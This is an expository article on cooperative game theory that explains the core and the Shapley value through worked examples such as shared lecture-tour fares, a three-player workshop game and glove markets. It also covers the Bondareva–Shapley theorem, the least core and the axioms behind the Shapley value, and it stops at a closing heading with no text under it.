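# Core stability and the Shapley value in convex cooperative games

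## Games in which a group divides what it earns

Cooperative game theory studies groups whose members can earn more together than apart, and how they might share the proceeds, given what every possible group could earn. The two main answers are the core and the Shapley value. The core is the set of divisions that give no group a reason to break away. The Shapley value, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is a single division that gives each member the average of what they add to the groups they could join. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, treats the core mainly as a prediction, since a group with a better option will presumably take it, and the Shapley value mainly as a view of what people ought to get. The two can conflict, but in 1971 Shapley published a proof that the Shapley value always lies in the core when the game is convex, meaning that a newcomer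 adds at least as much to a large group as to any smaller group inside it.

A problem about air fares shows where the conflict comes from. Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, imagines a mathematician who flies from Washington to lecture in New York, Boston and Chicago on one trip. The three hosts must share the $540 fare. Separate trips would have cost $120 for New York, $180 for Boston and $420 for Chicago, or $720 in all. If the hosts split the fare equally, each pays $180, but New York could bring the speaker by itself for $120. If they split it in proportion to the separate fares, each pays three quarters of what it would have paid alone: $90, $135 and $315. But New York and Boston then pay $225 between them, and a trip to just those two cities costs $180, so they would save $45 by dropping Chicago.

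The hosts want a way to divide the cost that is fair by some standard they all accept, and that leaves no group of them, pairs included, better off on its own. Charges of $60, $90 and $390 meet the second condition, since every pair pays $30 less than its own joint trip would cost. The Chicago host may still object to getting only $30 of the $180 that the tour saves.

### Players, coalitions and worth

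A player is any participant, such as a person, a firm or a town. A coalition is any group of players, including a single player. The grand coalition, written N, is the group of all n players. The worth of a coalition S, written v(S), is the total its members can earn together without the other players, and the worth of the empty set is 0. A game consists of a set of players and a worth for every coalition.

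The number of coalitions grows quickly with the number of players. Three players form seven coalitions, but 18 players form 262,143. Young describes 18 municipalities in southern Sweden that considered a joint water supply. Nobody could estimate the cost of a pipe network for every coalition, so Young works with six clusters of neighbouring towns, which form 63 coalitions.

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, gives the example of a landlord who owns a cornfield and a number of peasants who own nothing. A coalition of peasants is worth 0, and a coalition of the landlord and k peasants is worth the crop that k labourers can bring in. In another of Shapley's examples, each player holds either one left glove or one right glove, and a matched pair sells for a dollar, so a coalition's worth in dollars is the number of pairs it can make. In both examples,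 the game records only the total each coalition can earn, not who does what within it.

A split gives each player a payoff, with the payoffs adding up to v(N). For a split x, x(S) is the total that the members of S receive. Player i's marginal contribution to a coalition S is the increase in worth when i joins, v(S with i) minus v(S). It depends on who is already in the coalition. For example, a player with a right glove adds a dollar to a coalition that has a spare left glove, and nothing to any other.

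Most of the theory concerns superadditive games, in which two coalitions with no common member earn at least as much together as apart. The condition usually holds, because the two parts of a merged coalition can carry on as before. Ray's *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements* mentions models of matching, where output depends on who works with whom, as a place where it may fail. In a superadditive game, the players cannot earn more than v(N) by breaking up into separate groups, so they may as well all cooperate, and the only open question is how to divide v(N). Without superadditivity, separate groups might earn more in total than v(N), so v(N) might be the wrong amount to divide.

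The additive game is the extreme case, in which every coalition's worth is the sum of its members' individual worths. Each player adds the same amount to any coalition they join, so the players have no reason to dispute the division, and each receives what they would have earned alone.

### Three players and a total that varies

In a game with three players, A, B and C, no player earns anything alone, and A and B together also earn nothing. A and C together earn 24, B and C earn 31, and all three earn some total t. For example, C might own a workshop, and A and B might be craftsmen with no premises, B being the more productive.

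The total t depends on how well the two craftsmen work side by side, and below it takes the values 34, 46 and 61. The game is superadditive as long as t is at least 31, since otherwise B and C would earn more without A. Each player can join four coalitions (nobody, either of the others, or both), which makes twelve marginal contributions. Only three of the twelve involve t, and these are what each player adds to the other two.

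| Player | Joining nobody | Joining one other player | Joining both others | t = 34 | t = 46 | t = 61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 with B, 24 with C | t − 31 | 3 | 15 | 30 |
| B | 0 | 0 with A, 31 with C | t − 24 | 10 | 22 | 37 |
| C | 0 | 24 with A, 31 with B | t | 34 | 46 | 61 |

Paying each of the three players what they add to the other two would take more than the group earns. At t = 34, the payments would total 3 + 10 + 34 = 47, but the group earns only 34. The shortfall grows with t.

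An equal split always adds up to the group's total earnings t, but whether a pair could earn more on its own depends on t. When t is 34, each player gets 11.33, so B and C together receive 22.67, less than the 31 they can earn without A. When t is 46, they receive 30.67, which is still a third of a unit short. When t is 61, each pair receives 40.67, and no pair can earn more on its own.

Assuming that A, B and C earn nothing alone involves no loss of generality. Suppose A also has a private income of 10, B of 5 and C of 2. The worths become 15 for A and B, 36 for A and C, 38 for B and C, and t + 17 for all three. Every marginal contribution of A rises by 10, of B by 5 and of C by 2. If each player's payoff also rises by their private income, the difference between x(S) and v(S) does not change for any coalition S, so any group that wanted to leave still wants to, by the same margin. One can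 therefore subtract each player's solo worth at the start, study the remaining game, and add the solo amounts back at the end.

A change of units, say from dollars to cents, is just as harmless. Young calls two games strategically equivalent when one turns into the other by rescaling and adding a fixed amount for each player. Nearly all the division methods Young surveys, including the core and the Shapley value, give matching answers in equivalent games.

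### What the model takes for granted

A single number per coalition is a very compressed description, and it is adequate only under three assumptions.

In these games, money moves freely between the players. Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, separate two conditions for this. The rules must permit payments, and an extra dollar must be worth the same to a player however much money that player already has. The second condition is reasonable when the stakes are small relative to the players' incomes, but doubtful when they are large. In their example of a game that fails the first condition, three voters choose between two policies by majority. One policy is worth 10 each to the first two voters and nothing to the third, and the other is worth 15 to the third voter and nothing to the others. If votes can be sold, the first two can get their policy and pay the third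 5 each, so the payoffs are 5, 5 and 10. If payments are banned, the only possible payoffs are 10, 10, 0 and 0, 0, 15. A single total can't describe what such a group can achieve, so one has to list the possible combinations of individual payoffs. Theorists have not settled on one Shapley value for games of this kind, and Serrano counts three main versions.

Cooperative games assume that agreements are binding. Suppose two firms earn 2 each if both keep a promise and 1 each if both break it, while a firm that breaks the promise alone earns 3 and leaves the other with 0. With an enforceable contract, the pair is worth 4. Without one, each firm does better by breaking the promise whatever the other does, so together they earn only 2. Where contracts can't be enforced, v(S) therefore overstates what a coalition can count on. A line of research that began with the mathematician John Nash looks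 for bargaining procedures in which self-interested players reach the cooperative solutions on their own. According to the survey by Serrano (2020), such procedures now exist for the core and the Shapley value, among others.

The model assumes that what a coalition earns does not depend on what outsiders do. This assumption is the most likely to fail in practice, and the usual remedy is to define v(S) cautiously. Shapley defines it as the amount S can be sure of winning whatever the other players do, and warns that this is too pessimistic if the outsiders would have to hurt themselves to keep S from winning more.

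Ray makes the same complaint about two competing firms. For example, if the price in a market is 12 minus the number of units on sale and production costs nothing, two firms that each choose their own output will sell 4 units apiece at a price of 4 and earn 16 each. As a cartel they would sell 6 units at a price of 6 and earn 36 in total. But either firm could drive the price to zero by selling 12 units, so under the cautious definition a firm alone is worth 0, and a cartel that splits its 36 into 33 and 3 counts as stable. No firm would accept 3 when it could earn 16 by competing. Ray notes that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded the theory, saw this problem but went ahead because their method gave sensible results in examples.

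When the same market has three firms, a firm that quits the cartel earns 9 if the other two then separate and 16 if they stay together. Its equal share of the cartel's 36 is 12. Whether it should leave, and therefore the core, depends on what it expects its rivals to do. In *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) let a departing group assign a probability to each way the outsiders might arrange themselves and calculate its expected earnings. In this market, a firm will accept 12 if it thinks the probability that the others stay together is at most 3/7. If all three firms think the probability is higher, each wants more than 12, and no split of 36 can hold the cartel together.

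### Sharing costs

The lecture tour example was about sharing a cost, which fits the same framework with the inequalities reversed. Here c(S) denotes the least it would cost to serve only the members of S. A coalition sharing costs objects to paying more than c(S), just as a coalition dividing earnings objects to receiving less than v(S). The counterpart of superadditivity is that serving two disjoint groups together costs no more than serving them separately.

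One can also turn a cost problem into an ordinary game by defining a coalition's worth as what its members save by acting together, which is the sum of their solo costs minus c(S). For the tour, New York and Boston save 120, Boston and Chicago save 90, New York and Chicago save 60, and all three save 180. Charges of 60, 90 and 390 become payoffs of 60, 90 and 30. A pair is overcharged in the cost game exactly when its payoff in the savings game is less than its worth.

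Engineers and accountants reached this test before game theorists did. A 1933 American law set up the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams, and required it to divide the cost of its projects among their purposes, chiefly navigation, flood control and power. These purposes are the players in the game. In the figures that Young reproduces, three separate schemes would have cost about $554 million and a joint one about $413 million. Ransmeier, who studied the agency's methods in 1942, held that no purpose or combination of purposes should be charged more than a scheme built for it alone would cost.

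An equivalent rule, which sounds more like fairness than bargaining power, is that every group should pay at least what it adds to the bill. The rules are equivalent because the whole bill has to be paid. If everyone outside a group S together pays no more than their stand-alone cost, S must pay at least the rest, which is what S adds to the bill. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, give an example with three towns that can build one waterworks for $10.6 million a year. Charging by population would cost the largest town $7.07 million, although it could supply itself for $6.5 million. The two smaller towns would pay $3.53 million, although including them adds $4.1 million to the cost. The largest town would overpay by $0.57 million, the same amount by which the smaller towns would underpay.

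## The core: splits no group can improve on

The core applies Ransmeier's test for sharing costs to the division of earnings. It is the set of splits that give every coalition at least what it could earn on its own. A split x is in the core if

x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S, with x(N) = v(N).

Suppose a split x gives the members of some coalition S a total of x(S), which is less than v(S). They can leave, earn v(S) on their own, and share the extra v(S) − x(S) so that each of them gets more than under the split. Game theorists say that S can improve on the split, or block it. A split in the core is stable because no coalition can do this.

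In the game with the craftsmen A and B and the workshop owner C, suppose that all three together earn t = 34. B and C can earn 31 without A, so A can get at most 3. A and C can earn 24 without B, so B can get at most 10. Nobody may get less than the 0 they earn alone. Any split within these limits is in the core, so C gets between 21 and 34. The limits on A and B are the amounts each adds to what the other two can earn. In the core of any game, no player can get more than the amount they add, because the others would then get less than they could earn by themselves.

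| Total t | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 31 | no split | no split | no split |
| 31 | 0 | 0 to 7 | 24 to 31 |
| 34 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 10 | 21 to 34 |
| 46 | 0 to 15 | 0 to 22 | 9 to 46 |
| 61 | 0 to 30 | 0 to 37 | 0 to 61 |

For each total t, the core consists of all splits whose payoffs lie within that row's ranges and add up to t. Any average of two splits in the core is also in the core, because if both give a coalition at least its worth, so does their average. At t = 34, for example, (0, 0, 34) and (3, 10, 21) are both in the core, and so is the split halfway between them, (1.5, 5, 27.5).

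### Where the idea came from

The economist Francis Edgeworth described such outcomes in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). According to Serrano, Edgeworth called them "final settlements", meaning exchanges of goods that no group of traders could gain by reopening. Game theorists at Princeton came to the idea by a different route in the early 1950s. Donald Gillies discussed the core in his 1953 doctoral thesis, and Shapley lectured on it that autumn as a solution in its own right, writes Gordon (2000) in *Contextualizing "Edgeworth Market Games"*. Martin Shubik, an economist who had roomed with Shapley as a graduate student, long believed that this step was Shapley's. Shapley recalled that the idea had come up in their conversations when Shubik pointed out that it was already in Edgeworth. Shubik's 1959 paper "Edgeworth Market Games" made the connection in print, and Shapley and Shubik (1963),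 in *Concepts and Theories of Pure Competition*, still used "Edgeworth solution" as another name for the core.

Accounts differ on who first defined the core. Many name Gillies. Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, argues that Shapley gave the first definition, in 1955. The economist Blume, in *A short and nice survey of Loyd Shapley contributions by Larry Blume*, finds the modern core in both Gillies's thesis and a note Shapley wrote in 1952.

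The Princeton group also thought of the core as the set of splits that no other split dominates. One split dominates another if every member of some coalition prefers it and the coalition can earn enough to provide it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had built their solution, the stable set, on the same relation. Abe (2018), in *A New Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Nonemptiness of the Core*, proves that the two definitions give the same set whenever the inequalities have a solution. They can differ when a group is not worth forming. At t = 28, B and C could earn 31 alone, so the core is empty. But if nobody may receive less than they earn alone, a split that gives A nothing, B 4 and C 24 is undominated, since no other split of 28 gives both B and C more. In superadditive games the two definitions always give the same set.

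### When no split is stable

The core is empty when t is below 31 because the three players then lose money by working together. A core can also be empty when everyone could gain from cooperation. *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games* (Wolansky, 2015) gives an example in which three players earn nothing alone, any two of them earn 3/4, and all three earn 1. The game is superadditive, so the three do best as a single group. But if they divide the 1 equally, any pair receives 2/3 and could earn 3/4 on its own.

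An unequal split doesn't work either. Each of the three pairs must receive at least 3/4, which adds up to at least 9/4. But each player belongs to two pairs, so the pairs' shares always add up to twice the total of 1, which is 1/4 too little.

The bargaining can go in circles. Players 1 and 2 leave the full group and take 3/8 each. Player 3, who now has nothing, offers 0.45 to player 2 and keeps 0.30. Player 1 then offers 0.40 to player 3 and keeps 0.35, which leaves player 2 with nothing. Returning to the full group does not settle the bargaining, because in any split of 1 some pair gets at most 2/3, less than the 3/4 it can get by leaving.

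In a starker case from Serrano, three voters divide a dollar by majority rule. Any two of them can take the whole dollar, so for every proposed split some pair can do better, and the core is empty. Serrano describes an empty core as a situation of strong instability, but this does not mean the group will fall apart. Without an account of how the players bargain, the model does not predict which split they will end up with.

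### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

With three players, one can add up the pairs by hand. For larger games there is a general test from linear programming, the study of maximising or minimising a sum subject to linear inequalities. The Soviet mathematician Olga Bondareva published the test in Russian in 1963, and Shapley found it independently and published it in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967).

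Whether the core is empty depends on the smallest total payoff x(N) that satisfies every coalition, meaning that x(S) ≥ v(S) for every S. This total is at least v(N), since N is itself a coalition. If it equals v(N), then v(N) is enough to satisfy every coalition and the core is non-empty; if it is larger, the core is empty.

The second step looks for lower bounds on that total. Give each coalition S a weight λ(S) that is zero or positive, multiply its inequality by the weight, and add everything up:

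Σ λ(S) x(S) ≥ Σ λ(S) v(S).

On the left, each player's payoff appears once for every coalition they belong to, multiplied by that coalition's weight. Suppose the weights are such that, for each player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. Then each payoff counts exactly once, and the left-hand side is simply x(N). Weights of this kind are called balanced, and every set of balanced weights gives a lower bound:

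x(N) ≥ Σ λ(S) v(S).

If some balanced weights make the right-hand side larger than v(N), no split can satisfy everybody. This half of the theorem needs only addition. The other half needs the duality theorem of linear programming, which guarantees that the best lower bound one can find in this way equals the smallest possible total. Duality applies because both problems have solutions to begin with: one can satisfy every coalition by paying everyone enough, and one can always put weight 1 on N and 0 on everything else. So the core is non-empty if and only if

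Σ λ(S) v(S) ≤ v(N) for all balanced weights λ.

A game that passes this test is called a balanced game.

Shapley and Shubik (1968), in *On Market Games*, give balanced weights a natural interpretation as shares of time. Suppose each coalition S runs an activity that earns v(S) if all its members take part full time, and a fraction of v(S) if they all give it only that fraction of their time. Balanced weights are then an allocation of time in which each player's shares add up to exactly one full-time job. The simplest allocations divide the players into separate groups that each work full time. In others, players split their time between coalitions. With four players, for example, player 1 might spend a third of the time with each of players 2, 3 and 4, and those three might spend their remaining two thirds together. The core is non-empty exactly when no allocation of time earns more than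 all the players working together full time.

In the three-player game where pairs earn 3/4, if each player spends half the time with each of the other two, each pair earns 3/8 and the three pairs together earn 9/8. This is more than the 1 that the full group earns, so the core is empty. In the voting game, the same schedule earns the pairs 3/2 in total, which is also more than the full group's 1, so that core is empty too.

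There are infinitely many timetables, but Shapley and Shubik point out that it is enough to check the minimal ones, which cannot fill everyone's hours if any coalition is dropped. In a superadditive game, one can also ignore any timetable that includes two coalitions with no common member, because merging them loses nothing. For three players, this leaves only the timetable in which each pair works half-time. A superadditive three-player game therefore has a non-empty core exactly when the worths of the three pairs add up to no more than 2v(N). In the workshop game the pairs add up to 0 + 24 + 31 = 55, so t must be at least 27.5, which superadditivity already guarantees.

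Every convex game passes the balance test, but some games that pass it are not convex. The game at t = 34 is one of them, because A adds 24 to C alone but only 3 to B and C together.

### Two kinds of game with a core

Shapley and Shubik used the theorem to show that every model in a large family of economic models has a core. In these models people trade goods and money, and each trader's valuation of goods is concave, which means that the average of two bundles is worth at least as much as the average of their values. Traders who divide their time among several trading groups could do at least as well by trading all together, with each trader taking the average of the bundles they would have held in the various groups, weighted by the time spent in each. These averages use up exactly the goods that exist, and concavity makes them worth at least as much as the original bundles were on average.

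The same argument works for any smaller group of traders, so every part of such a market has a core too. Shapley and Shubik also proved the converse, that if a game and all its smaller parts have cores, some market of this kind produces the game. A game can have a core even when one of its smaller parts does not. In one of their examples, four players earn 2 together, any three earn 1, and any two of the first three earn 1. Every other pair and every single player earns nothing. Paying everyone 1/2 is stable. Without player 4, the other three are in the same position as the voters dividing a dollar, and no split is stable.

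Abe's paper gives a different test that uses no linear programming. It starts from games in which every coalition is worth 0 or 1 and the full group is worth 1. Such a game has a nonempty core exactly when some player is indispensable, meaning that every coalition without that player is worth 0. Giving that player everything is then in the core, because coalitions that include the player already receive 1, the most they can earn, and all other coalitions earn nothing. In the voting game every player is dispensable, so the core is empty.

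Abe proves that a game in which single players earn nothing and no coalition has negative worth has a nonempty core exactly when it is a sum of scaled copies of these simple games. The workshop game at t = 34 is the sum of three. The first gives 21 to any group with C and at least one craftsman, the second gives 10 to any group with both B and C, and the third gives 3 to any group with both A and C. They add up to 24 for A and C, 31 for B and C, and 34 for all three. Paying the 21 to C, the 10 to B and the 3 to A gives the split (3, 10, 21), which is one corner of the core.

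The inequalities also appear outside economics. Madiman (2008), in *Cores of Cooperative Games in Information Theory*, applies them to sources of related data that are compressed separately. Suppose two sensors each record 8 bits, 5 of which are always the same for both. Together they hold 11 different bits. Each sensor must send at least the 3 bits that the other lacks for a receiver to recover everything. The core contains every split of the 11 bits that meets these minimums, such as 3 and 8, or 5 and 6. The core is non-empty for any number of sources, so compressing them separately takes no more bits in total than compressing them together.

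### Too many stable splits, or only a harsh one

A non-empty core usually contains many splits, and its definition does not rank them. At t = 34, the workshop owner might receive 21 or 34. At t = 61, C might receive any amount from nothing to everything, and the split would still be in the core. If two people earn 100 together and nothing apart, any division of the 100 is in the core, including 100 for one and 0 for the other.

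At the other extreme, the core may contain a single split that looks unreasonable. In a glove market with three players, the only left glove belongs to player 1, while players 2 and 3 have one right glove apiece. A matched pair is worth 1, so v(1,2) = v(1,3) = v(1,2,3) = 1, and all other coalitions are worth 0. Players 1 and 2 can earn the full 1 without player 3, so player 3 can get at most 0. The same is true of player 2, because players 1 and 3 can also earn 1. The only split in the core is therefore (1, 0, 0).

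Competition between players 2 and 3 drives their shares to zero. If player 2 were to receive 0.10, player 1 could instead offer 0.05 to player 3, who would otherwise get nothing. Player 2 would then have to accept less to stay in the deal, and the same argument applies to any positive share.

With more players the outcome is just as extreme, and a single glove can change it. If 1,000 people own a left glove and 1,001 own a right one, any one owner of a right glove can drop out without reducing the number of pairs. So each of them gets 0, and each owner of a left glove gets 1. If two owners of right gloves leave, each remaining one gets 1 and each owner of a left glove gets 0. With 1,000 of each, the core contains every price from 0 to 1 for a left glove.

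This is quite a sensible description of a competitive market, since a good in surplus does tend to fetch a low price. Shubik's 1959 paper contains a similar result, that a monopolist with enough customers captures nearly all the gains from trade in the core. Serrano describes the general theorem that Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved in 1963. Every outcome of a competitive market is in the core, and as more copies of each trader join the market, the core shrinks until only those outcomes remain.

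It is less convincing with three players. Players 2 and 3 could agree to sell only as a team. Player 1 would then face one partner instead of two competing sellers, and any division of the 1 between player 1 and the team would be stable. The core inequalities don't reflect this threat, because two right gloves are worth nothing by themselves. The split (1, 0, 0) is also not obviously fair, since player 1's glove is as useless without a right glove as a right glove is without player 1's.

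### The least core

When the core is empty, the players may still want the split that comes closest to being stable. One way to find it is to let every coalition other than N fall short of its worth by some amount ε:

x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε.

The least core is the set of splits that satisfy these inequalities for the smallest ε that allows any solution. In 1966, Shapley and Shubik studied relaxed versions of the core, which they called quasi-cores. One can think of ε as a penalty for leaving, such as legal fees or the trouble of starting again. If every coalition faces a penalty of at least ε, none has a reason to leave.

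In the game where pairs earn 3/4, adding up the three relaxed conditions gives 2 ≥ 9/4 − 3ε, so ε is at least 1/12. The equal split achieves this bound, since each pair gets 2/3, which is 1/12 less than 3/4. No other split does, so the least core contains only (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Under this split, a pair that must pay more than 1/12 to break away will stay. An outsider could also keep the group together by adding 1/8 to the pot, which would raise the total to 9/8 and let each player have 3/8.

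The definition also works when the core is not empty, in which case the smallest ε is zero or negative. The least core then consists of the splits that make the smallest margin of any coalition as large as possible. In the workshop game at t = 34, that margin is 1.5. A earns nothing alone and receives 1.5, while B and C together receive 32.5, which is 1.5 more than they earn without A. B can still get anything from 1.5 to 8.5, with the rest going to C. If we then make the next-smallest margin as large as possible, and so on until only one split is left, we get the nucleolus, which here is (1.5, 5, 27.5).

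The least core gives an awkward result at t = 28. B and C can earn 31 without A, so the three would do better to split up, but suppose that some rule obliges them to stay together. The smallest ε is then 1.5, which is a shortfall, whereas t = 34 gave a margin, and A's payoff must be −1.5. A therefore has to pay the others to belong to a group that A's presence makes poorer, although A could earn 0 alone. This happens because the definition allows a single player the same shortfall as a coalition of any size. Another version allows each coalition a shortfall in proportion to its number of members. A would then pay 1, and B and C would together receive 29, which is 2 less than they could earn on their own.

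## The Shapley value: pay by average contribution

The Shapley value gives exactly one split for every game, whereas the core can contain many splits or none. In *A value for n-person games* (1953), Shapley wanted to put a number on the prospect of having to play a game, so that people could compare it with other prospects. Each player's number is their average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the players could join the group.

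### Orders of arrival

Suppose the players enter a room one at a time, and each receives the amount by which their arrival raises the worth of the group in the room. The worth starts at 0 and ends at v(N), so the payments always add up to v(N). The vector of these payments is called the marginal vector for that order of arrival.

In the workshop game, C can earn 24 with A, 31 with B and t with both. At t = 34, C receives nothing if it arrives first and the whole 34 if it arrives last. The Shapley value removes this dependence on arrival order by averaging C's payments over all orders, with equal weight on each.

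| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 10 | 24 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 0 | 31 |
| C, A, B | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 31 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 8.5 | 20.5 |

With more players the list of orders soon becomes unmanageable, but many orders give a player the same amount. What player i adds depends only on the set S of players who are already there, not on the order in which they came. The members of S can arrive in |S|! orders, and the n − |S| − 1 players who come after i can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. Out of n! orders in all, this gives the formula

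φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, including the empty one.

For three players, the weights are 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining each of the other two alone, and 1/3 for joining both. The workshop game then gives, for any t:

- A receives 24/6 + (t − 31)/3 = 4 + (t − 31)/3.
- B receives 31/6 + (t − 24)/3.
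- C receives (24 + 31)/6 + t/3 = 55/6 + t/3.

Shapley later described the value as what a player can expect to add to a randomly formed coalition, where every size is equally likely and so is every coalition of a given size. For example, suppose one, two or three peasants working on a landlord's land produce crops of 6, 10 and 12. The landlord is equally likely to join after none, one, two or three of the peasants, and so receives (0 + 6 + 10 + 12)/4 = 7. The three peasants share the other 5 equally.

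### Four axioms

The arrival story is easy to grasp, but it does not explain why anyone should accept the result as fair. Shapley's argument was that only one rule meets a short list of conditions, or axioms. A rule here is any method that assigns a payoff to each player in every game. In the usual modern version there are four axioms:

- Efficiency: the payoffs add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: two players receive the same if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them.
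- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, coalition by coalition, then each player's payoff in it is the sum of their payoffs in the other two.

The average over arrival orders satisfies all four. The payments in every order sum to v(N), so their averages do too. A null player receives 0 in every order. Swapping two symmetric players in an order swaps their payments, and the average includes both orders, so the two players receive the same amount. In any order, a player's marginal contribution in the sum of two games is the sum of their marginal contributions in each, so the averages also add.

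Proving that no other rule satisfies the axioms is harder. The proof uses unanimity games as building blocks. For any coalition T, the unanimity game on T gives a worth of 1 to every coalition that includes all of T, and 0 to every other coalition, like a contract that pays out only if every member of T signs. If all these worths are multiplied by some number c, players outside T are still null players and get 0. The members of T are symmetric, so they get equal amounts, which add up to c by efficiency. Each member of T therefore gets c/|T|. The null player, symmetry and efficiency axioms determine these payoffs without additivity.

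Every game is a sum of such games. The amount c for each coalition T is its dividend, d(T), which is the part of T's worth that no smaller coalition inside it accounts for:

d(T) = v(T) − the sum of the dividends of all smaller coalitions inside T.

One starts with single players, whose dividends are their solo worths, and works upwards. In the workshop game the single players and the pair of craftsmen have dividends of 0, A and C have 24, B and C have 31, and all three have t − 55. Adding up the dividends of all the coalitions inside S gives back v(S). Additivity then fixes the payoffs in the whole game:

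φ_i = the sum of d(T)/|T| over all coalitions T that contain i.

The Shapley value divides each coalition's dividend equally among its members. At t = 34, the dividend of the full group is −21, because C's two partnerships would earn 55 if C could run both at full strength, but the three players together earn only 34. Each player bears a third of this shortfall, or 7. A receives 12 − 7 = 5, B receives 15.5 − 7 = 8.5, and C receives 12 + 15.5 − 7 = 20.5, as in the table of arrival orders.

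Shapley's original theorem covered only superadditive games, and a game worth −21 to the full group and 0 to every smaller coalition isn't superadditive. Moving the negative term to the other side solves this. The workshop game plus 21 times the unanimity game on all three players equals 24 times the unanimity game on A and C plus 31 times the one on B and C. All of these games are superadditive, so the axioms apply to each, and subtraction gives the workshop game's payoffs.

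Dubey (1975), in *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, gave a simple uniqueness proof that covers all games. The paper also considered voting games, in which a coalition is worth 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. If a rule has to cover only the usual voting games, where a winning coalition still wins when others join it, the axioms no longer single out one rule. Additivity never applies, because the sum of two such games gives the full group a worth of 2 and so is not a voting game. Dubey replaced additivity with a variant that suits these games, and the Shapley value was again the only rule left.

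### How fair are the axioms?

Three of the axioms state familiar ideas of fairness: the group hands out everything it earns, a player's name doesn't affect their pay, and a player who contributes nothing gets nothing. All three are still open to dispute. For each of the four axioms, a well-known rule breaks it and keeps the other three, and these rules give very different results at t = 34.

| Axiom given up | Rule | A | B | C | Total |
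|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shapley value | 5 | 8.5 | 20.5 | 34 |
| Efficiency | Banzhaf value | 6.75 | 10.25 | 22.25 | 39.25 |
| Symmetry | Arrival in the order A, B, C only | 0 | 0 | 34 | 34 |
| Null player | Equal split | 11.33 | 11.33 | 11.33 | 34 |
| Additivity | Nucleolus | 1.5 | 5 | 27.5 | 34 |

The Banzhaf value is a player's average marginal contribution when every coalition is equally likely, whatever its size. Its payoffs need not add up to v(N) (the efficiency property), which rules it out for sharing a bill. But *Necessary players and values* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, García-Jurado and colleagues, 2024) points out that efficiency is not essential in every application. Geneticists, for example, have used both the Shapley and Banzhaf values to rank genes by relevance, which does not require dividing a total.

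People who want to favour some players, for instance because of seniority, can drop symmetry. The mathematician Robert Weber worked out which rules then remain if nobody may receive a negative payoff in a game where newcomers never reduce the total. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) explains that these rules are exactly the averages of marginal vectors in which some arrival orders may count for more than others.

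Anyone who thinks that membership or need creates a claim has reason to reject the null player axiom. A member who is too ill to work adds nothing to any coalition, so the Shapley value gives that member nothing, while an equal split gives them the same share as everyone else.

Additivity is the most criticized axiom, because it is hard to see what it has to do with fairness. Serrano regards it as little more than a mathematical convenience, and *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) also finds it less morally appealing than the other axioms. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, gives it a more concrete interpretation. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the workshop earns 34 or 61. A would get 5 in one case and 14 in the other, or 9.5 on average. If the three settle before the toss, they face a game with an expected total of 47.5, and the Shapley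 value again gives A 9.5. Additivity means that each player's expected payoff is the same whether they settle before or after the toss.

That is convenient, but a critic could object that the two cases should affect each other. If A does badly when the workshop earns 34, A might reasonably ask for extra compensation when it earns 61, which an additive rule cannot provide.

### Pay that depends only on one's own contributions

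In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, Young (1982) characterizes the Shapley value without assuming additivity. Young instead uses a condition called strong monotonicity, which applies to any two games with the same players. If a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in the other, the player's payoff must be at least as large too. Young proves that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that satisfies this condition. The published version appeared in 1985.

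Strong monotonicity implies that a player whose marginal contributions are the same in two games gets the same payoff in both. The proof uses only this consequence of strong monotonicity. In a game where every coalition is worth 0, every player gets 0 by symmetry and efficiency. A null player in any other game has the same marginal contributions as in this one, so it also gets 0.

The rest of the proof is by induction on the number of coalitions with a non-zero dividend. Suppose the rule agrees with the Shapley value on all games with fewer such coalitions. If player i does not belong to one of these coalitions, deleting its dividend leaves i's marginal contributions unchanged, because i's arrival never completes that coalition. So i's payoff is the same in both games, and in the smaller game it equals the Shapley value. The remaining players belong to every coalition with a non-zero dividend.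 They are symmetric, so they share equally what the others leave, and the Shapley value gives them the same. In the workshop game, for example, we find A's payoff by deleting the dividend of 31 that belongs to B and C, find B's by deleting the dividend of 24 that belongs to A and C, and give C the remainder.

Young's result makes additivity harder to reject, because someone who accepts efficiency and symmetry but not additivity must also reject the idea that pay should depend only on a player's own marginal contributions. This idea has a long history in economics as the principle of paying workers and owners of capital for what they add to output. But paying each player what they add by joining all the others doesn't work, because the payments rarely sum to v(N).

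Hart describes a repair that he and the economist Andreu Mas-Colell published in 1989. They give each game a single number, its potential, and pay each player the amount by which the potential falls when that player leaves. These payments must always add up to the group's worth. Only one set of potentials meets this condition, apart from a constant added to all of them, and the resulting payments are the Shapley value. At t = 34 the potential is 20.5 for the whole group, 15.5 for B and C, 12 for A and C, and 0 for A and B. A therefore gets 20.5 − 15.5 = 5, B gets 8.5 and C gets 20.5. The calculation uses only the game and the smaller games inside it, so it doesn't require a principle about adding unrelated games together.

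### Fair splits that a group can improve on

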